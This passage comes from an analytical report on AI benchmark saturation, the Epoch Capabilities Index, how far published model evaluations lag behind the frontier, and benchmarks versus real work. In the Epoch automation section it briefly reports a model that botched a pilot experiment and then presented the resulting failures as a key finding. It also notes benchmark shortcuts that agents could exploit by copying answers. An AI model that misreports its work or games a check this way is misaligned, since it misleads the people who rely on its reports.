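Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. This is the study's best evidence that design affects saturation, although the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average and the researchers couldn't fully separate the effects of age and design.

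Benchmarks with more questions also tended to be less saturated. This is partly due to the formula, in which a larger $n$ shrinks the noise and lowers the index for the same scores. But longer tests do have a real advantage, because they can detect smaller differences between models.

Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference to how soon the top scores bunched together. This goes against a common assumption, but the study compared 52 public benchmarks with only 8 private ones (56 and 4 in another version of the paper), so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Keeping questions private is worthwhile either way, because it also protects against leaks.

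Several other features that people expect to help didn't:

- Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice or other fixed answers.
- Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
- Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated, but not significantly so after the researchers allowed for age.

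### Scores on five well-known benchmarks

The table gives the best score reported when each benchmark was new and the best recent one.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Recent best score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) | 22 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | 18 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) | 8 |
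| FrontierMath | under 2% (November 2024) | 94% (September 2026) | 22 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (August 2024) | 74.9% (August 2025), abandoned by OpenAI in February 2026 | 12 |

The two scores in a table row don't always come from the same kind of test. The 8% for Humanity's Last Exam comes from the paper of the same name that introduced the benchmark (Phan et al., 2025). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the 74.2%, which Claude Fable 5.2 scored with tools. Some of the rise may therefore come from the tools rather than the model.

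The setup mattered even more on ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The 79% in the table is Claude Fable 5.2's score, which Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

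The ARC-AGI-2 figure for OpenAI's o3 comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025), and the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the same ARC Prize results. *FrontierMath* (Glazer and colleagues, 2024) reported the first score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and *AI wasn't overhyped* (Todd, 2026) reported the latest. Epoch AI has added a harder tier since the launch, so the two scores may not cover the same problems. Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, but had expected a score of only 32% by the end of 2026.

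The table covers famous benchmarks, which are a selected sample and shouldn't be read as typical. Four of the five became well known partly because models failed almost completely at first, which left room for the kind of large rise that journalists and developers like to report. A benchmark where scores rise by a few points a year gets little attention. Akhtar and colleagues found several older tests that still distinguished between the best models, such as BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

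Their examples can also go out of date. They listed ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had resisted saturation, using leaderboards from before the February preprint. By November, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 left only 4.2 points of room for improvement.

### How Epoch's index gets past the ceiling

If every test lasts only a year or two, measuring progress over five years means joining tests together. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, then look for the values that best fit the known scores:

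$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-curve that METR uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve.

The joining works through models that took more than one test. Here is a made-up example with three models, each released a year apart, and two benchmarks with a slope of 1:

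| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | 1% | −0.4 |
| Middle | 85% | 10% | 1.7 |
| New | 98% | 50% | 3.9 |

Progress seems to slow down on the easy test, where scores rise by 45 points and then 13, but to speed up on the hard test, where they rise by 9 points and then 40. Comparing the middle model's scores on the two tests gives the difference in difficulty (about 3.9 units), which puts all three models on one scale. On that scale, each year's improvement is about the same. This method works even if the old model took only the easy test and the new model took only the hard one.

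Ho and colleagues fitted their statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out AI models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Because only the differences between capabilities matter, they had to choose a zero point, and used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark. The published index uses a more readable scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. If an AI model has several scores on one benchmark, the index uses the highest, according to Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of how far published papers lag behind the frontier.

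On the original scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The best-fitting break in the trend was in April 2024, when the rate went from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That fits the faster growth in METR's time horizons from 2024, though the two aren't fully independent because they cover many of the same models. The method for finding such breaks also falsely detected a speed-up 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

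The method's biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on programming and worse on a test that uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If developers focus mostly on skills that benchmarks cover, the index will rise faster than general ability does. The method also assumes that scores from different setups are comparable, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

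The index doesn't remove the ceiling completely. On the S-curve, going from 98% to 99% takes as big an improvement as going from 50% to 67%, so near the top a single error in the answer key can hide a large difference in capability. If the newest models scored close to 100% on every benchmark in the collection, the index could show only that they were better than the older ones. At the other end of the scale, Ho and colleagues think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them. The index keeps working only if people keep making harder tests and enough models take both the old and new ones.

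### What a saturated test can still teach

Making harder tests takes time, and models improve in the meantime. One example is MirrorCode, a programming benchmark by Epoch AI and METR in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model can read the documentation and run the original, and its own version must produce exactly the same output on hundreds or thousands of tests, some of them hidden.

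Tom Adamczewski, who led the engineering of Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, expected it to be very hard for AI, but he says in an Epoch AI discussion that many of the tasks from the early phase were saturated before the benchmark came out. By the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The rebuilt program failed one of 2,001 tests. *MirrorCode* estimates that the same work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI.

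The saturated tasks were still informative, because they showed that AI could do some programming projects that take people weeks, if the goal was specified exactly. How far this extends to ordinary software work is less clear, since few real projects come with a finished program to copy. The models had also probably seen some of the original programs in training. Epoch AI thinks memorisation doesn't explain most of the results but can't rule out that it helped.

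MirrorCode as a whole still had room for higher scores at launch. Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. MirrorCode's developers, quoted in Clark (2026), estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Epoch AI has since dropped the smallest programs from its leaderboard, so later scores there aren't comparable with those in the MirrorCode paper.

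CORE-Bench shows how much researchers can learn by keeping a saturated test instead of replacing it. In the hard version, an AI agent gets the code and data from a published scientific paper and has to reproduce the results. In October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 26.7% on the benchmark's 45 tasks. Better agents soon scored close to 100%, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined what the benchmark could still measure.

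The researchers first read the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers that an agent could copy from a file without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to encounter them. The researchers fixed or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. The best agent then solved all 39 and the next four solved 38 each, so the saturation wasn't just a result of the shortcuts. With only 39 tasks, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 91%.

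On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 scored 84.6%, up from 26.7%, with the same reasoning setting as before but different agent software. The tasks had changed too, so the software doesn't explain the whole rise. But it clearly mattered a lot, because the newer GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with OpenAI's own agent software and 51.3% with the software from the earlier test. So 26.7% was probably not the limit of what GPT-5 could do, even when that score was published.

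Agents with equal scores also differed in ways that matter to users. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 on a high reasoning setting both got 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Five agents that Nadgir and colleagues ran repeatedly succeeded 93% of the time on average but reported an average confidence of only 32%. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so a user couldn't rely on it to decide which results to check.

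Finally, the researchers tested whether such a capable agent helps people. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 other papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. The sessions without an agent took 2.1 times as long. The real difference may be larger, because five of those sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with an agent did. The experiment was small and the researchers were their own subjects, but it measured how much time an agent saves people, which accuracy on CORE-Bench couldn't show even before scores reached the ceiling.

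## How far behind the newest models is published evidence?

In 2026, a typical paper comparing language models came out about 17 months after the newest model it tested. The largest developers now replace their flagship, the most capable model they offer to the general public, every nine or ten weeks. By the time a paper comes out, the newest model it tested usually has several successors.

### How often the newest model changes

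The table lists Anthropic's flagship models since August 2025, with launch dates from Anthropic's *Release notes*. The launch date for Fable 5.2 is inferred from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which gives 9 November 2027 as the earliest date Anthropic could retire the model. For Anthropic's other active models, the earliest retirement date is exactly a year after launch.

| Flagship | Launched | Days after the previous one |
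|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |

The median interval is 70 days and the average is 66. Choosing which models to list involves some judgement. This list leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic nevertheless called the best in the world for coding when it came out in September 2025. Including it would cut the average to 58 days.

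OpenAI has released models at about the same pace, with seven successors to GPT-5 in about 15 months, or one every nine weeks, not counting specialised coding models. After GPT-5 in August 2025, it released GPT-5.1 in November, according to Willison's *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show GPT-5.2 in use by 10 January 2026 and give launch dates of 5 March for GPT-5.4 and 9 July for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 came out in April. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

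Google updates its largest models less often. It released Gemini 3 Pro 154 days after the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 93 days after that. It released no newer Pro model before early September 2026, but it released four versions of the smaller Gemini Flash between May and September, the last two only 23 and 20 days after their predecessors. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that customers could use Gemini 4 Neon in one of the company's security tools by 23 November.

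Many of these releases are small improvements that wouldn't overturn much. Willison, a programmer, counts three times in the same period when models became able to do something substantially new for him: reliable everyday coding in November 2025, solving hard problems given only a goal and some tools in the summer of 2026, and 3D modelling and game design that autumn. A single developer released two or three flagship models for each of these advances. In a talk in September 2026, Willison reassured his audience that designing a fun game still seemed to need a human. By 20 October, Claude Opus 5.5 had made his game more fun at his request.

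### Same name, different product

Developers also change products without renaming them. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on an answer in ChatGPT at the Standard and Light settings. It also reduced the time at the Extended setting by mistake, and didn't restore it until 4 February. A researcher who tested the Extended setting in ChatGPT during those three and a half weeks tested a weaker system than a researcher who tested it before the change, though both could accurately report the same model name and setting.

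Sometimes a model's name is redirected to a different model. When Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, it redirected the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A program written for the old model would have kept running but received answers from the new one. A study that collected data under the old name before and after that date would have mixed results from two models under one name.

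Newer models may not support the settings that older studies used. Many evaluations set a model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, to zero so that the results are easier to repeat. According to Anthropic, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any temperature except the default. Anyone repeating one of these evaluations on those models has to change the method as well as the model.

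### Models that nobody can test again

Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can check old results on it. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 exactly a year after launch and Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. A typical 2026 paper reports on models that are 17 months old, so a Claude model of that age would often be retired before readers saw the results. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retirement. It has committed to preserving the old models and hopes to make them publicly available again someday.

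For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues used a language model to find named models in the abstracts of biomedical papers, then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common ones. This gave 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model had already retired when the paper came out or had a retirement date within two years of publication.

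Only 2.9% of the mentions were of models that had retired before publication, so readers could still rerun most of the tests soon after publication. But the figure varies a lot by model. A third of the 172 papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it. The overall figure is low partly because Wolfrath and colleagues counted models without a retirement date as available, including GPT-4o, which accounted for about 15% of the mentions.

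Open-weight models don't have the problem, because anyone can download their parameters and keep running them. These models made up only 12% of the mentions.

### How old are the models in published papers?

*When Technology Outruns Science* is the broadest study of model age, covering 1,845 publications from 2023 to 28 November 2026, mostly journal articles. Each compared language models with each other or with a standard such as human performance. The study uses the age of the newest model in each publication, so the other models tested were often older.

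| Year | Publications | Median model age | Age exceeded by the oldest tenth | Share published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 days | 365 days | 69% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 days | 654 days | 90% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 days | 996 days | 92% |
| 2026 | 732 | 531 days | 1,295 days | 97% |

A successor here means a later model from the same developer or product line. The last column leaves out the few papers whose model had no identifiable successor.

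The rise from 2023 to 2025 is partly an artefact. Most of these papers test chatbots, and ChatGPT only came out at the end of 2022, so a 2023 paper could hardly have tested an old one. The sampling changed too, because nearly all the papers from 2023 and 2024 came from existing systematic reviews, while nearly all those from 2026 came from new searches. The levelling-off is better supported, because among papers found by search, the median was 537 days in 2025 and 523 in 2026.

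The median doesn't show that a growing group of papers test only very old models. In 2026, a tenth of the papers had tested nothing released in the previous three and a half years. Some researchers may have chosen old models deliberately, for instance to repeat an earlier study, but dates alone don't show how many.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in 5,343 medical papers. Newer releases were available for 94% of them, and the median model age was 14.2 months. The health-related papers in *When Technology Outruns Science* have the same median. This agreement is reassuring, though the two samples may well share papers.

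Another medical study, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026), found a steeper rise. It collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and could calculate a lag for the 5,775 that named a model in the title or abstract. The mean lag rose from about 4 months (1.33 quarters) at the start of 2023 to about 18 months (6.08 quarters) in the second quarter of 2026.

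Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that if medical papers had kept testing the same mix of model families as in 2023, their lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. Researchers did move to newer models, which offset an estimated 56% of the ageing that would otherwise have occurred (95% confidence interval 50 to 65).

How this study classifies model names could bias the result in either direction. It puts "ChatGPT" in the same family as GPT-3.5, so a 2026 paper that tested the current ChatGPT but gave no version would look years out of date. The main analysis also appears to assume that a study used a recent version of any family it named. If the family was still receiving releases, this would make a test of an early version, such as the original GPT-4, look more current than it was. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues instead assumed that every study used the earliest version, the lag grew about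 twice as fast.

The 40 papers and reports that Iacono audited had a lower median model age of 281 days, but he chose them to cover a wide range of subjects and publication routes. Fourteen of them (35%) were preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, compared with 8% of the publications in the larger sample. Still, 35 of the 40 tested at least one model family that already had a successor on the market. A journal published one of the papers just three days after accepting it, but the newest model in that paper was already about 287 days old.

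### Where the delay arises

Most of the delay comes before peer review. *When Technology Outruns Science* includes 545 journal articles that list when the journal received the manuscript. The newest model in an article was a median of 299 days old on that date, and publication took another 137 days. Of the articles published after a successor's release, 80.6% were also received after that release.

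The same data suggest that most papers would still be a model behind if peer review were instant. Of the 538 articles with both a receipt date and a known successor to their model, 92% came out after the successor, and 74% would have done so even if every journal had published on the day of receipt. Faster review would still help, since 137 days is long enough for Anthropic to release two flagship models.

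Most of the difference between the most and least current papers also arises before submission. In the quarter of articles with the oldest models for their year, the newest model was a median of 719 days old when the journal received the manuscript, compared with 110 days in the quarter with the newest models. Review also took longer for the first group, at 169 days compared with 79, but the time before submission accounted for 84% of the difference in average model age at publication.

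It is less clear what happens in that time. A team may start with an old model, wait for ethics approval, recruit participants, spend months writing, or submit to several journals in turn, and the receipt date doesn't show which of these caused the delay. Studies with human assessors, which might be expected to take longer, used somewhat older models than automated ones (a median of 315 days against 261). But the difference could easily be due to chance, and the audit could classify only 40% of the papers. More complicated evaluations didn't use noticeably older models than simple ones.

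Preprints tested newer models than journal articles did. The median model was 218 days old when a preprint was posted and 299 days old when a journal received an article. After adjustment for the year and how the audit found each paper, the average difference was 109 days (95% confidence interval 66 to 152). This difference was no longer statistically significant in a fuller analysis that also adjusted for which model each paper tested. The preprints and articles were mostly different studies, so the result doesn't show that a given team would have used a newer model if it had planned a preprint.

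In Iacono's sample, the median model age was 56 days for preprints and 395 days for journal articles. But in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old. Checking which model a preprint tested is therefore more reliable than going by its date.

Randomised trials, which usually count as the strongest medical evidence, test some of the oldest models. In a study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, the median trial used a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the gap is due to the choice of model rather than the time trials take. Their main evidence is that trials were no further behind than other studies when the model family was still receiving releases. The difference came from discontinued families, which 62% of trials tested, compared with 16% of preprints.

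Slow trials may be a bigger part of the explanation than Bin Tareaf and colleagues allow. Suppose a team started a trial with GPT-3.5 in 2023, when it was a normal choice, and published in 2025. By then the family was no longer receiving releases, so the trial would count as having tested a discontinued family, even though it fell into that category because it took two years. The comparison within current families also rests on only 22 trials, and on a measure that probably understates how old their models were. Either way, their suggestion to design trials so that researchers can swap in a newer model partway through is sensible.

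### How far the models are behind in capability

The same delay leaves a paper further behind when models are improving faster. METR's two main estimates are that the frontier's time horizon doubles every 212 days or every 131 days. Over the 531 days between a typical model's release and the paper about it, the time horizon would grow about sixfold at the slower rate and about seventeenfold at the faster one.

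Gringras and Salahshoor measured the capability gap directly. They had a language model read the abstracts of papers from January 2022 to April 2026, and kept 18,574 that tested named models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. For the 12,668 papers whose model had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), they compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 ECI points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points.

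The gap between the frontier and the models in papers grew by about 4 points a year. The frontier itself rose much faster, by 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the models in papers were also improving, but more slowly.

Papers are probably still falling further behind the newest models in capability, even though their lag in months has stopped growing, because models have been improving so fast. Neither audit shows this directly. Model age levelled off between 2025 and 2026, but the capability data end in April 2026 and mostly cover the years when model age was still rising.

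The 10.45 figure may be too high. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text gave the date of testing, so the researchers had to estimate it for most papers. If their estimates tended to be too late, they would have compared the tested models with newer ones that hadn't been released at the time, which would inflate the gap. Among the 746 papers that stated the date and had an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

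The smaller figure may not be right for the whole literature, because teams that report their test dates may also be more careful in other ways, including in their choice of model. An earlier audit of medical papers in leading journals, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite, found that 50.9% gave the test date, so papers that give it probably come disproportionately from better journals. The true median is probably between 3.5 and 10.5 points. At the pace of improvement between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, that equals about two to seven months of progress, not counting time spent on writing and review.

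Part of the gap arises because researchers often test a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is already available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Gringras and Salahshoor call this tier lag. A team could eliminate it by paying for the stronger model, unlike the part of the gap that comes from models released after the tests were run.

None of these audits reran the experiments, so a large gap is only a reason to retest a finding. That reason is stronger when an old model failed a test, because its failure is weak evidence that newer models would fail too. If an old model passed, newer ones probably would as well.

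### Results about one model, conclusions about "AI"

These delays would do less harm if papers limited their conclusions to the models they tested. As mentioned in the first section, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3 to 57.9) draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general. They had a language model classify each abstract, then corrected the total for the model's likely errors.

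The habit seems to be spreading. In the uncorrected data, the odds that an abstract generalises in this way rose by 23% a year. At that rate, a share of 45% one year becomes about 50% the next. The trend could partly reflect changes in how well the classifier read newer abstracts, but it also held among just the papers whose models had scores on other capability scales.

Gringras and Salahshoor describe an imaginary but realistic clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini with a bare prompt, no reasoning mode, no tools and no web search. Its abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads either one cannot tell that the tested system was small, old and poorly equipped.

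Even full papers often omit a model's exact version or settings. Among full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated whether it was on. Just seven of the 40 papers and reports in Iacono's audit identified the exact version of a model. In the study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, 67.8% of the medical literature records that named a model gave a version, date or similar detail, but only half of the randomised trials did. That figure comes from titles and abstracts, so some trials may have given the version elsewhere in the paper.

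Small shortcomings compound, so a paper could miss most of what current systems can do even if no single choice looks unreasonable. If a study falls short of the best available set-up in nine ways, and each reduces performance by 10%, it will get 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the best set-up's performance. Using ratios from published comparisons instead, Gringras and Salahshoor get about 12%. The calculation is only illustrative, because it treats the losses as independent and some of the ratios also include the effect of switching models.

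### When the same ability becomes available to anyone

Claims about what anyone can obtain go out of date at different times from claims about the best models, because developers of closed models control who uses them and can release them in stages. Axios reported that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and kept its strongest cybersecurity capabilities for trusted testers. A claim such as "only approved users can get an AI that does this" can therefore stay true for some time after the first such AI exists. It usually becomes false when an open-weight model can do the same.

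*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

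The open models did worse in a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the leading model even when it came out. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open-weight model, and others can be further behind. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests.

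Price also affects how widely an ability spreads. One full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

Open-weight models take 4 to 7 months to match closed models' hacking ability, which is short compared with the delays in publishing. Journals alone take about four and a half months from receipt to publication. By the time a typical paper on a closed model's hacking ability appears, 17 months after the model's release, an open-weight model could have matched it for most of a year, so the closed developer's safeguards may no longer limit who has that ability. AISI measured the 4-to-7-month delay only for cybersecurity, and it could be longer or shorter in other fields.

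The delay before open-weight models catch up might also change after a large jump, such as the one AISI saw with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. With the same delay, open-weight models would have caught up between August and November, but AISI warns that its results don't predict whether they will, so somebody has to test the newest ones to find out. If one does match them, the change is permanent, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copies. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to suspend access to Fable 5 three days after launching it.

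## Do benchmark trends overstate how fast real-world claims age?

Benchmark trends clearly overstate how much real work AI can do unaided, but there is much less evidence that they overstate how fast it is improving at that work. If AI does worse at real work than on benchmarks but improves just as quickly, claims about real work will start to fail a year or two later than the benchmarks suggest. If it also improves more slowly, those claims could last many years longer.

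### The objection, step by step

Benchmark builders mostly choose tasks that a program can score. The newsletter Understanding AI describes METR's time-horizon tasks as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified, and says most AI benchmarks are similar. METR itself has become more careful about this, and in a revised version of its 2025 paper it narrowed the title from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

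Developers can also train models most effectively on tasks of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good scores. This has worked well for coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The method is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

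Real work is messier than benchmark tasks because, as METR points out, most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no algorithm can score. In METR's original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

If all this is right, "AI can't manage a research project" could stay true long after models have solved every research benchmark.

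METR's choice of tasks could also make growth look faster than it is across all work. Like most benchmark developers, METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Benchmarks seldom include tasks that look out of reach for a decade, so a lack of progress on those tasks doesn't slow the trend. The same selection could make current models look more capable than they are.

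### How models do on real work

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR also saw models improve over time. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no evaluation was useful, unless an evaluation can meet the bar without being useful. The change still suggests that models can improve noticeably within a year at something no program can score. But verbal ratings don't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

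In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his tasks over to AI, which failed all of them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger test of six models on five kinds of task, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees, where 100% meant the task would be fine to automate. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work the models produced.

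An automatic score could easily miss some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from but still produced a cluttered chart.

Epoch AI later repeated the exercise with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

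The claim that no model meets the standard has therefore remained true through several releases, but some narrower claims have not. Epoch AI dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models have learned to do, the average score will understate how fast models are improving.

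Results also vary widely within a single company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

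News coverage turned the second figure into a stronger claim. According to the summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents fail 75% of these coding tasks. But that 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a person intervened, and such interventions are common. In OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

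### Are real-world horizons 33 times shorter?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure the gap. Naam compared the time horizons that benchmarks would predict for OpenAI's and Google's models with the length of task those models complete 80% of the time inside the two companies. The predicted horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam calculated the predictions from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index; they are not METR's measurements.

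He also puts the frontier's 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If he used the same internal figures throughout, the predictions behind the ratios of 33 and 41 were 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

The horizon of 6.6 hours at 80% success seems reasonable. Press reports in November gave models such as GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a working week at 50% success, which would mean about 10 hours at 80% if their success curves had the same slope as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% is harder to defend, because the same slope would imply a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours. The ratio of 33 is therefore more credible than 133.

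OpenAI's published success rates provide a rough check on the 12-minute figure. EconoTimes reports them for two groups of tasks, sorted by how long a person would need. The lower half of the table applies METR's S-curve to those rates, assuming that typical tasks in the two groups take a person 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
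| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 16-minute estimate for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so his ratio for OpenAI is about right if the success rates are accurate. But the check is weak because both groups of tasks have success rates below 50%, and estimating the 80% horizon means extrapolating far beyond them. That horizon would be 34 minutes if the October success rates were 48% and 33%, but less than 4 minutes if they were 44% and 37%. The 50% horizon would stay between 1.6 and 2.6 hours. The check also covers only OpenAI. Naam's ratio for Google relies on the model card, or technical description, of Gemini 4 Argon.

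Part of the gap may come from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know their own systems, the same job would count as much longer on METR's scale, and adjusting for this would shrink the gap from a factor of 33 to a factor of between 2 and 7. If OpenAI's estimates are also for newcomers, the gap stays at 33.

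Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for things that turn out to be badly specified or can't work, but METR tries to keep such tasks out of its tests. If a tenth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if a fifth were impossible, it would need to succeed on all the others. Naam lists impossible tasks among the criticisms he responds to.

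### A lower level or slower growth?

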